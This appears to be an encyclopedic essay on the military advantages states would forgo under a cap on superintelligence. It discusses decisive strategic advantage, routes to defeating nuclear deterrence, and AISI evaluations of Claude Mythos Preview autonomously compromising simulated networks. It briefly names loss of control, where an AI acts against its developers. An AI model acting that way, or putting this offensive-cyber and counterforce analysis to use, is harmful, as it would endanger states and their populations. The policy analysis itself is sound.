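# Military advantage as a cost of capping superintelligence

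## What a ceiling on superintelligence would take from states

Superintelligence means artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, from research and engineering to planning and persuasion. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is less capable, matching humans at most of those tasks. Some researchers and legislators want governments to agree to stop AI development short of superintelligence. States that joined such an agreement would give up, among other things, weapons, defences and sources of secret information that they might otherwise have had, and they would have to trust their rivals to do the same.

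American officials blur the terms AI, AGI and superintelligence. The *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the rivalry with Beijing, counts as AGI systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which comes close to superintelligence. By November 2026 the Trump administration preferred "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. So in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, from the same month, "SI" covers tools that speed up ordinary military decisions. An American official who talks about leading in superintelligence may therefore mean leading in chips or chatbots.

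A ceiling is an agreed limit on how capable AI may become, or on automated AI research, that leaves weaker systems in use. The limit on research matters because many experts expect that once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, human researchers will no longer limit the pace of progress, and any gap between the leader and the others will widen by itself (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*). Some proposals go beyond a ceiling. Representative Yassamin Ansari, quoted by VOA, wants Congress to ban superintelligence and also to pause advanced AI development, and the pause would hold back systems well short of superintelligence.

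A ceiling on superintelligence would take from a state whatever it would have gained above the ceiling. Suppose a city forbids buildings of more than ten storeys. An owner who had planned fourteen loses four floors but keeps ten, and a neighbour who had planned eight loses nothing. Similarly, states would keep translation software, coding assistants and drone navigation, which fall below the ceiling, and would gain more from them as firms and armies learned to use them.

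The size of the loss also depends on how well the permitted systems do the same jobs. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, makes the related point that AGI turns into national power only where it performs specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. If a weaker system finds enemy submarines nearly as well as a superintelligence would, a state under the ceiling loses only that small difference in detection.

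The value a state gives up under a ceiling is an expected value, so each gain should be weighted by the chance that it would have come at all. Superintelligence may prove harder to build than its promoters think. It may also lead to loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop. Amadori and colleagues describe two camps that both expect very fast progress but disagree about this risk. The "dominance doctrine" holds that the first state to build superintelligence will control it and so command everyone else, while the "extinction doctrine" holds that nobody will control it. A government that leans towards the extinction view should assume that it would never have gained much of the value above the ceiling.

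### What armies and spies would lose, and what everyone else would

The expected national security value of superintelligence has three parts. The largest and least certain is decisive advantage, a lead that lets one state impose its will on all the others. For example, a state might use an AI-designed cyberattack to disable a rival's command network and missile forces, then order the rival to shut down its own AI programme. According to Amadori and colleagues, believers in such a lead also expect it to come from means such as coordinated drone swarms, new weapons of mass destruction, and missile defences good enough to remove the threat of mutual destruction.

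Deterring rivals is a more modest aim. A state deters an attack by making it look futile or ruinous. Nuclear powers do this with a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and retaliate, such as missiles on submarines. A government with no hope of dominating anyone could still want superintelligence to hide its submarines, to keep its command links working under cyberattack, or to persuade Beijing that a landing on Taiwan would fail. In 2024 the USCC warned that China's rapid technological progress "may erode deterrence and stability in the Pacific". The warning covered several technologies, including batteries and biotechnology, so it is weak evidence about superintelligence in particular, but it does show how American planners think about falling behind.

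Another possible loss is intelligence dominance, a lasting lead in collecting and interpreting secrets and in breaking into an adversary's systems. Britain had a small version of this when it read German Enigma traffic in the Second World War, which was valuable only as long as the Germans did not know. A superintelligence might find unknown flaws in the software of a rival's ministries, copy their messages, and read all of them, while human analysts can read only a fraction. Governments already organise around this kind of contest. In April 2024 China broke up its Strategic Support Force and placed a new Cyberspace Force more directly under its top military leadership, according to the USCC. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that a technological lead was the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks, The Straits Times reported.

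The civilian value of superintelligence lies in economic growth, new drugs and faster scientific discovery. CNAS lists economic growth and new military capabilities as separate ways AGI could shift power between Washington and Beijing, a useful distinction even though a richer state can buy a larger army. Chinese planners seem to think first of the civilian side. The country's economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the race idea, points out that the national AI+ Initiative aims most urgently at growth and the problems of an ageing population. Much of that programme could probably continue under a ceiling, since putting ordinary AI into factories and hospitals does not obviously require a system beyond the best human minds. It is harder to say how much new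 science a ceiling would allow, because the discoveries people hope for from superintelligence are by definition ones that weaker systems would miss or reach late.

### Decisive strategic advantage, from a book to a recommendation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he asked whether one AI project could get far enough ahead of the rest to do as it liked with the world. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, reports that Bostrom defined the term as a lead, in technology and in other respects, large enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". This standard is high and, by the short definition in EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, relative to the agent's situation, so a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today.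 Dominating a country is also harder than destroying it. Russia and the United States, for example, can each wreck the other but not rule it.

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb after 1945 is a doubtful precedent for the military advantage a state might gain from superintelligence. Members of an online reading group debated the case in *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a discussion of a chapter by Bostrom. One thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities while it built more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities might only have pushed it to overrun the rest of Europe. A third added that a government with an even chance of hegemony and an even chance of destruction would probably decline the gamble. Paul Christiano,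 an AI researcher, accepted that a very fast and surprising jump in AI capability could produce a decisive lead, but otherwise saw little reason to think AI exceptional.

These are forum comments, and nobody can test an alternative 1946, but they show that the idea requires a large lead, gained before rivals can adjust, and a leader willing to use it. Mateusz focuses on the size of the lead, recalling that the United States failed to get its way in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq although it was far stronger than its opponents. The comparison is loose, since remaking a country's politics with tolerable losses is a different task from disarming a rival. His other observation is more useful for judging what a ceiling would take from states. A lead that falls short of decisive can still improve a state's bargaining position or its odds in a war, so a ceiling would take something of military value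 from the leader even if world domination was never possible.

The idea gained ground in Washington between 2022 and 2024. Transformer reports that after the release of ChatGPT, senior officials under President Biden came to believe that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. The most widely read statement of these beliefs was *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He argued that a lead of only months during an explosion of AI progress could be decisive, even against nuclear deterrents, and called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy capacity to stay ahead of China.

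The USCC delivered its report to Congress that November. The first of its ten key recommendations was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The recommendation included multiyear contracts for the leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and a "DX rating", the highest priority in the defence procurement system, for goods that the AI industry needs. All twelve commissioners voted for the report. The original Manhattan Project produced the first atomic bombs during the Second World War (Tong, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, Reuters). In February 2025, two of the commissioners were still making the case for the programme to Axios (2025).

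The recommendation rests on a belief in first-mover advantage, the difference between what the first state to build a technology gains and what the second gains. The USCC wrote that whichever country leads in technologies with such advantages "will tip the balance of power in its favor". If the second state could build the same system six months later and enjoy nearly the same benefits, the first-mover advantage would be small and the case for a crash programme would be weak.

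The commissioners' evidence about China was weak. The journalist Garrison Lovely, whose criticism Mateusz reports, noticed that they had cited nothing to show that the Chinese government was trying to win a decisive advantage through AGI. Nearly two years later, in August 2026, CNAS found that AGI was moving up Beijing's list of priorities, though it was not the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley and might never become one. CNAS also rejected the premise that building AGI automatically gives any country geopolitical dominance.

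### Gains that need a loser

Scholars of international relations have long argued over whether states care about how much they gain or about who gains more. An absolute gain is one that a state keeps even if its rival gains as much. A relative gain is a lead over a rival, so one side's gain is the other's loss. A ceiling on superintelligence would take both kinds from states. Some of the lost benefits would have been useful whatever rivals built, but a military advantage would have lasted only until rivals built equally capable systems.

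In 1988 the political scientist Joseph Grieco challenged the then influential theory that cheating is the main obstacle to agreements between states and that good institutions can overcome it. He argued that, with no world government to protect them, states also fear that a partner will gain more than they do, even from an agreement both sides keep, and later use that advantage against them. They may therefore refuse a deal that would leave both better off. He expected this fear to be stronger between adversaries than between allies, in security than in trade, and where gains convert easily into power.

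Robert Powell argued in 1991 that states can care about gaps in power without having any taste for being ahead. They care about a gap when a rival could use it against them, which depends on how much a state would lose by fighting. If the losses would be small enough to make war a real option, today's gap can lead to tomorrow's defeat, and cooperation breaks down when it benefits one side more. If war would be ruinous, the same two governments can accept unequal gains. The argument applies to superintelligence because a decisive strategic advantage would let one side fight with few losses. A government that believes in such an advantage has reason to care intensely about small gaps, while one that expects nuclear weapons to keep war ruinous can focus mostly on its own gains.

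Most military value is relative. Decisive advantage is entirely so, since two states cannot both impose their will on each other, and intelligence dominance is largely so. Most civilian value is absolute. A cancer drug discovered in an American laboratory works as well in Chengdu, and a Chinese patient who recovers takes nothing from an American one. Aschenbrenner made the same distinction in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote. He proposed that once the United States was clearly winning, it should keep its lead but offer China a share of the peaceful benefits of superintelligence in return for a nonproliferation regime.

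Some military gains are not purely relative. Deterrence is only partly so, since both sides can have a secure second-strike force at once and each may be safer for it. Defence against third parties is mostly an absolute gain. If AI helps the United States to stop a terrorist group from making a pathogen, or to close software flaws before criminal gangs find them, China loses nothing and may well benefit. A ceiling would deprive both countries of this security gain, which they could in principle share.

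Market share is partly a relative advantage, although it looks like ordinary commerce. David Sacks, as White House AI adviser, defined winning the AI race as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's" (quoted in Transformer). Two countries cannot both supply the dominant standard. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were already widely used across the American economy, and that Beijing was deliberately spreading them to make other countries dependent. The chairmen compared them to the Huawei and ZTE equipment that small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked, and that later cost taxpayers billions of dollars to remove. A firm that saves money with a Chinese model gains in absolute terms, but the resulting dependence gives China a relative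 advantage. A ceiling would leave most of that dependence in place, because these models are already available and fall below any limit on superintelligence. The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) covers a similar concern about supply in its chapter on China's bid to control AI "from wafer to weights".

The distinction between relative and absolute gains matters for a ceiling because both sides give up their relative gains together. A state that accepts a limit loses its chance of being ahead, but also its risk of being behind. For two evenly matched rivals, these roughly offset, and what they still give up is mainly growth, medicine, science and shared kinds of defence. A state that was confident of winning gives up more. Breakout, which means secretly or suddenly building past an agreed limit, would give one side the whole relative gain while the other was still keeping its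 word. A government can therefore believe it would give up little under a ceiling and still fear signing one. Each case where governments have faced this kind of choice raises two questions: what would a state lose if everyone kept the limit, and what would it gain by breaking the limit alone?

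## Whether superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent

Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that any state could use superintelligence to impose its will on all the others. The United States, Russia and China could each suffer a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker's cities, so none of them, however rich or well armed, can dictate terms to another on matters the other considers vital. If superintelligence could remove that ability to retaliate, the first state to build it would gain an enormous military advantage, and a cap would deny every state the chance to gain it. If not, states would give up much less military advantage by accepting a cap.

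### The case that a short lead would be enough

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence would bring a real military advantage by speeding up research. Billions of copies would work as scientists and engineers, each better than the best human. A government that set them to work on weapons could, he thinks, fit a century of military progress into less than ten years, the equivalent of going from horses and rifles to stealth aircraft and intercontinental missiles. A state that reached superintelligence one to three years before its rivals would then have weapons decades ahead of theirs.

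He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much such a gap matters. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, which was well dug in and at least matched the American-led coalition in troops and tanks. The coalition had guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, and better sensors and tank sights, a lead he puts at 20 to 30 years. It won the ground war in 100 hours, with 292 dead against Iraq's 20,000 to 50,000, and lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. He also cites Iran's 2024 attack on Israel, when Israeli, American and allied defences stopped a reported 99% of some 300 missiles and drones.

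Aschenbrenner lists several ways a lead in superintelligence could defeat nuclear forces. Better sensors would find the quietest submarines and mobile launchers. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could slip behind enemy lines and sabotage the warheads, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. He expects a lead of a couple of years to bring complete dominance.

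Neither analogy fits the nuclear case. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and Washington would have seen the war very differently if one Iraqi missile could have destroyed an American city. Coalition aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks, with almost complete control of the air, and the US Air Force could not afterwards confirm that the aircraft had destroyed any. A 99% interception rate also gives much less protection against nuclear warheads, since three out of 300 would still get through. The Gulf War supports only the weaker claim that a technological lead of decades can make a conventional war very one-sided.

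There is better evidence that AI can speed up research. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) point out in *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, a paper from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, that AI helped to identify nearly 400,000 new stable compounds. Finding that many would have taken more than a century at the earlier rate of about 2,500 a year. But this work was largely computation, and turning a promising compound into tank armour still takes furnaces, tests and factories.

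RAND, an American research organisation, describes the same fear more cautiously. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd published a paper in February 2025 on the problems AGI might pose for national security, and Mitre summarised it for a Senate subcommittee the next month. The first problem Mitre (2025) lists in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* is the sudden emergence of a decisive "wonder weapon". His example is a tool so good at finding and exploiting flaws in enemy networks that it delivers a "splendid first cyber strike", leaving the victim unable to strike back by cyber means. This is a much smaller advantage than the one Aschenbrenner describes, because a country that has lost its cyber forces still has its missiles.

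Mitre also told the senators that, judging by the history of military innovation, adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it first. If that holds for superintelligence, a state could develop it first and still lose the advantage to a rival that equipped its forces sooner. In a video that accompanied the testimony, Mitre advised the government to look for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon", but he did not claim that such a weapon exists or will exist.

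How much military advantage a state would gain from superintelligence depends on which kind of dominance it brings. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", which lets a state subdue its adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence, from a "strategic monopoly", which upends the nuclear balance and leaves rivals at that state's mercy. Only a strategic monopoly would give a state a decisive strategic advantage over another nuclear power, and to get one it would have to prevent or survive retaliation.

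### Four routes to disarming a nuclear power

Nuclear states protect their weapons in different ways. The United States divides them among underground silos, submarines and bombers. Britain relies on submarines alone, while Russia and China also move missiles around on large trucks. An attacker could try to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once, which strategists call a "splendid first strike", but it would have to find any submarines and trucks carrying them. It could also try to shoot down whatever its enemy launched in reply, or use a cyberattack to stop the launch order from getting through. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed these possibilities in a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours.

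**Finding submarines.** Radio waves, including radar, hardly penetrate seawater, so navies mostly hunt submarines by sound. Only low-frequency sound travels far, it bends and scatters, and a modern submarine makes less noise than the ocean around it. According to Winter-Levy, nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could help by finding faint patterns in data from thousands of sensors, including magnetic detectors that respond to steel hulls and satellite radar that might detect a submarine's wake. Pimpale (2026) says in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that satellites sending laser pulses into the sea could also detect a submarine within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather, and that underwater drones would then follow it.

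Most submarine specialists are sceptical. Eli Sanchez, in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar offered a real, though incremental, improvement. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, points out that navies can use the same new sensors and underwater drones to protect their own missile submarines from hunters. *Transparent Oceans?* (2020) is more pessimistic, and warns that hiding submarines may be impossible by the 2050s. Sanchez and Stefanick judge technologies that engineers can already describe, so their work is weaker evidence about methods a superintelligence might invent.

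Cote (2019) argued that how easily a submarine can hide depends on whose it is, who is hunting it and where. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was good at following Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through the narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Russia and China now tend to keep their submarines in defended waters near home. A defender can also jam sensors or confuse them with decoys that play recordings of a submarine.

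However well a superintelligence analyzed sensor data, it could not hear a submarine that no sensor had picked up. The attacker would need enormous numbers of sensors and drones, some of them in waters that its enemy patrols, and would have to strike every submarine at the same moment. Missing one would be a disaster, because a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on an online forum, the attacker might also have to use nuclear warheads against large areas of ocean to be sure of hitting a submarine. This would be especially hard for China, which has about 600 warheads.

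**Tracking mobile launchers.** Missile trucks survive by hiding under bridges, in tunnels or under netting, and by moving at night or under cloud. Radar satellites can see through darkness and cloud, and *AI and ISR*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, cites research suggesting that a moderately sized constellation could watch most of the likely deployment areas almost continuously. AI is well suited to analysing the data, because the United States already collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read. Better intelligence would probably help more directly here than on the other three routes.

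The attacker still needs a warhead to arrive before the launcher has moved away. If a launcher drives at 60 kilometres an hour and a missile takes 30 minutes to reach it, the launcher could by then be anywhere within a circle of about 2,800 square kilometres. Pimpale notes that missiles fired on a low path from submarines could cover 2,000 kilometres in about 10 minutes, which shrinks the circle to around 310 square kilometres. Doubling the launcher's speed quadruples the area. Roads and terrain reduce these areas, and satellites that could guide a missile in flight would reduce them much further. The defender can shoot at the satellites, put nets over its roads, or build decoy launchers, none of which requires advanced AI.

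A missile defence would have less than half an hour to stop a long-range missile flying between the United States and Russia or China at about 20 times the speed of sound. In the middle of the flight, warheads coast through space, where a light decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead, so the defence may waste interceptors on decoys. Just after launch the rocket is slower and easier to hit, but an interceptor has to be close by already. Interceptors would therefore have to be kept in orbit, where most would be over the wrong part of the planet at any given moment. The forum essay on the second strike estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 of them to be sure of stopping a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile.

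AI could design lighter interceptors and get better at telling warheads from decoys. But it would learn this from data about the enemy's decoys, which the enemy can corrupt by faking its missile tests. Russia or China could also launch many missiles from one place, use hypersonic weapons that change course, or attack the defences first. Winter-Levy estimates that a system that might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's, would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years. Even with good designs, putting thousands of interceptors into orbit would take rockets, factories and time, and the enemy could watch the construction from the ground.

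**Cyberattack on command systems.** American nuclear command and control has more than 150 systems, including warning satellites, radars, command centres and radio links. A successful intrusion might blind the early warning network or block the order to launch. Pimpale thinks outright hacking is unlikely, but that AI systems as good at finding software flaws as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could help an attacker delay or confuse a response. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible route for AI and also the hardest to assess, since outsiders know little about the networks.

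Defenders can disconnect critical systems from other networks and run several systems on different software and frequencies. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, to open if they conclude that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system, Perimeter, to launch retaliation automatically if the national leadership appeared to be dead. An attacker skilled at writing malicious code would still need access to an isolated network and knowledge of its secret layout. The attacker also cannot rehearse on the real network, because the victim might mistake the test for the start of a nuclear war.

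### What the chance of total success looks like

The attacker's task gets harder quickly as the number of targets grows. If it strikes 100 launchers, each independently with a 99% chance of destroying it, the chance that none survives is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37%. At 99.9% each, the chance is about 90%. To be 99% sure of destroying them all, the attacker would need a chance of about 99.99% against each one. The defender can lower the attacker's odds by building more launchers, provided that the attacker does not become more reliable in the meantime.

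| Attack | Chance that none survives | Average number that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 100 launchers, 99% success against each | 37% | 1 |
| 100 launchers, 99.9% success against each | 90% | 0.1 |
| 200 launchers, 99% success against each | 13% | 2 |
| One cyberattack on all 100, with a 90% chance of working | 90% | 10 |

The first three rows assume that each strike succeeds or fails independently. A cyberattack on a shared command link breaks that assumption, because a single flaw can disable every launcher that relies on the link. Building another hundred launchers on the same link would not help the defender. But if the defender has quietly fixed the flaw, all 100 launchers can fire. Separate strikes that are each 99.9% likely to succeed give the attacker the same 90% chance of complete success as the cyberattack, but when they fall short the attacker usually faces one missile, rather than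 the whole force it would face after a failed cyberattack.

The defender's best protection against a shared weakness is to vary its systems. If it divides its launchers among three independent networks, and an attack on each has a 90% chance of working, the chance that all three attacks work is 73%. Physical strikes can also share weaknesses, since a decoy that fools the attacker's targeting software once may fool it everywhere. A planner who multiplies 100 separate probabilities may therefore be badly overconfident.

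Missile defence can make up for some misses. If every launcher carries one warhead, and interceptors stop nine out of ten warheads that survive a 99% effective strike, the chance that nothing gets through rises from 37% to 90%. Cyberattack can also help by delaying retaliation while the attacker hunts for the remaining weapons. Testing the four routes separately and finding that each fails will therefore somewhat underestimate the danger.

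*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper on the AGI race, gives a formula for when these chances make a first strike worthwhile. Let π be the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I the cost of mounting the attack. Striking is worthwhile only if the value of victory is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Leaving out the cost of the attack, victory must be worth more than about 1.7 times the damage from retaliation if the chance of disarming the enemy is 37%, and about a tenth of that damage if the chance is 90%.

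Much then depends on whether a leader can trust the 90% estimate. Suppose the true figure is equally likely to be 90% or 37%. The average chance of success is then about 64%, and victory must be worth nearly 0.6 times the damage, more than five times the earlier threshold. A leader cannot test the estimate, because nobody can rehearse a strike on another country's whole nuclear force.

### Fearon's reply, and the best answers to it

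In "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", a chapter in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the political scientist James Fearon makes the strongest case that deterrence would survive. He uses "AGI" broadly enough to include superintelligence. He objects that people in this debate can give AI any power that physics allows, so that every defence fails by assumption, and he tries to set limits on what AI could do. He argues that if a general chooses the direction of an attack by tossing a coin in private, AI cannot predict it until the order goes out. He also points out that a disarming strike has thousands of steps, many of which depend on information the attacker does not have, and that it happens only once, so it cannot be improved through daily use as an air traffic system can.

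Fearon also doubts that an attacker could block every means of delivery. If missiles stopped working, a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities, as traffickers smuggle drugs, or release underwater drones near its ports. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it worries about American missile defences. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, China and Russia could put missile submarines in Lake Qinghai and Lake Baikal, out of reach of enemy navies, an idea he credits to Andrew Lim. He has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders, but thinks nuclear deterrence might not be among the five worst problems in such a world.

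Pimpale replies that countermeasures can exist and still cost too much. Missile defence has been uneconomic because interceptors cost more than the missiles they stop. In his example, an extra missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. If AI did most of the engineering, an interceptor might cost $100,000, and the state adding missiles would go broke before the state intercepting them. The same would apply to finding new silos or submarines.

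He expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, but his example needs interceptors to become a hundred times cheaper. A tenfold fall would only make an interceptor as cheap as a missile, before counting decoys. He also cites the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and administration account for half to two-thirds of spending. Removing those costs entirely would make rockets two to three times cheaper, and the rest of the saving would have to come from production and parts. He argues that some of it could, because testing and engineering make up much of the price of components. Interceptors could still become cheaper than missiles, but this depends on manufacturing as much as on intelligence.

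Time is a more serious problem for Fearon's argument. Generous and colleagues note that the United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, and that even modest changes to a warhead typically take ten years. Winter-Levy says the danger depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than other states adapt. Some advances would also be hard to see. A state that covered the oceans with sensors or launched thousands of interceptors would alert everyone, but one that suddenly became much better at reading satellite images it already collected might not. Its rival might be vulnerable for a few months or years without knowing it.

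The Los Alamos authors nevertheless expect that the United States could probably always keep some way to inflict unacceptable damage in retaliation, by preparing many different kinds of weapon, including designs it has developed but never deployed. They warn that this could set off a destabilising arms race. Some of Fearon's own remedies are dangerous too. A bomb hidden in a foreign city deters only if the other side believes it is there, and a government that suspected one might panic. Fearon accepts that efforts to restore the ability to retaliate could be costly and dangerous even if they succeed.

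Another answer to Fearon is that an attacker may not need complete success. Academic theorists of mutual destruction tend to think that victory would be meaningless if even a tenth of Russia's arsenal hit American cities. American policy has long aimed at damage limitation, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Pimpale adds that precise missiles could use small warheads with little fallout, and that a disarming strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which would weaken the moral restraint on attacking as well as the military one. But both arguments assume that a leader would be willing to lose some cities, and a democratic government that was not already facing destruction would have to want victory very badly to accept that.

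Fearon's argument is more convincing about what the attacker can know than about how fast the defender can respond. If AI improves over decades, the countermeasures he describes will probably work. If one state makes several years of progress in a few months, they may come too late, although that state would also need time to build weapons, train forces and become confident in its plan.

### Outgrowing a rival instead of disarming it

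A state might try to win without attacking its rival's nuclear forces. If superintelligence made its economy grow by tens of per cent a year, it could acquire far larger conventional forces, buy allies away from its rival, and leave the rival to decline. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives this path more weight than a sudden attack. It suggests that a leading state could press its demands one at a time, each too small to justify nuclear war, while using deniable cyberattacks to slow its rival's industry and propaganda to convince the rival's elite that resistance is hopeless. The Soviet Union collapsed without being defeated by an American army, partly under the economic strain of competing with the United States.

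North Korea is the best evidence that a nuclear deterrent can hold against a much richer rival. Winter-Levy says the United States and South Korea together have an economy about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, and still cannot make Pyongyang give up things it cares about. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome can outbid the richer one. Economic growth would improve a state's position in many contests but would not let it march into a nuclear rival's capital.

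Even if nuclear deterrence holds, Fearon accepts that AI could help a state take or hold territory that a nuclear opponent values less than survival, or defeat a country without nuclear weapons. Taiwan is the obvious worry, because better targeting might help Beijing disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack. But Fearon guesses that AI will on balance favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground.

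Outgrowing a rival is also slow, and the rival can see it coming. China has its own AI industry and could respond in kind. According to the forum essay, the United States would probably fail to undermine China's deterrent, but the danger is greater for Russia, which has almost no ability to compete in AI, and greatest for smaller nuclear powers. The essay's forecast for Russia is speculative, since a government that saw itself becoming irrelevant might take nuclear risks while its threats were still credible.

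### The size of the prize, and the effect of believing in it

A strategic monopoly would be the largest military advantage in history, but it is improbable. A state would need a lead of years or an explosive burst of progress, a rival unable to respond with AI of its own, several methods of disarmament that worked together, and a leader willing to trust an untested plan. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale's longer paper, sets an even higher standard for a decisive strategic advantage, which requires a state to disable every other country's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage. An American strike that disarmed China would not meet that standard, because Russia would still have its missiles. There is no sound way to estimate the probability numerically. It looks small against China, larger against a nuclear state without advanced AI, and too uncertain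 in any case for governments to ignore.

Military dominance below the nuclear level is less valuable than the ability to defeat a nuclear deterrent, but it is much more likely, and a state could still pursue part of it with the AI systems that a cap permits.

Leaders can act on the belief that superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent even if that belief is false. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of Kreps and colleagues, stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology, and Mitre told the Senate that perceptions of a first-mover advantage could matter as much as the technology itself. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that once preventive strikes look more feasible, every nuclear power has to assume that its own forces are at greater risk. A frightened government might build more warheads, give local commanders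 authority to launch, or fire on the first warning of an attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to launch in a crisis.

The same belief raises the apparent gain from cheating on a ceiling. Aschenbrenner dismisses a treaty on superintelligence as fanciful because he expects each side to fear that the other will break out and win everything. If Fearon is closer to the truth, a state that broke out secretly would gain much less than everything, and its rival would have more time to respond. But a government would have to believe this to act on it. Horowitz (2026) argues that the more confident nuclear states are in their ability to retaliate, the less likely they are to integrate AI in ways that speed up escalation. That confidence would also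 make a ceiling easier to accept, so quieter submarines, better decoys and separate command networks could make an agreement less risky to sign.

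## Claude Mythos Preview and the military value below a ceiling

A ceiling would leave every AI system below it in use, and some of those systems already have military value. The clearest example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026. Governments and companies came to treat it as a security asset because it could break into computer networks with little human help. If armies and spies already get much of what they want from models like this one, they would give up less under a ceiling set above those models.

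### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested Mythos Preview before its release. The tests included capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden string of text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025, and that Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

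Such tasks test one skill at a time, while a real intrusion takes dozens of steps. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must explore it and complete 32 steps in sequence to take over all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes.

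In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control equipment, though it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model, tested a month later, finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

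OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was close behind, and Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 runs in AISI's first test of it, and AISI's figure in May was 3 of 10. Ten runs are too few to rank models this close together, since a model that succeeds in 3 of 10 could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%.

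A spy agency would care about volume as well as reliability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a full-length run with Opus 4.6 at about $85. If a run with Mythos Preview cost ten times as much, attacking a thousand networks as weak as the simulated one, once each, would cost about $850,000. At three successes in ten, the runs would capture 300 networks for less than $3,000 each. A human expert who spent 20 hours on each network would need about ten years to attempt all thousand.

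### From weak networks to hardened ones

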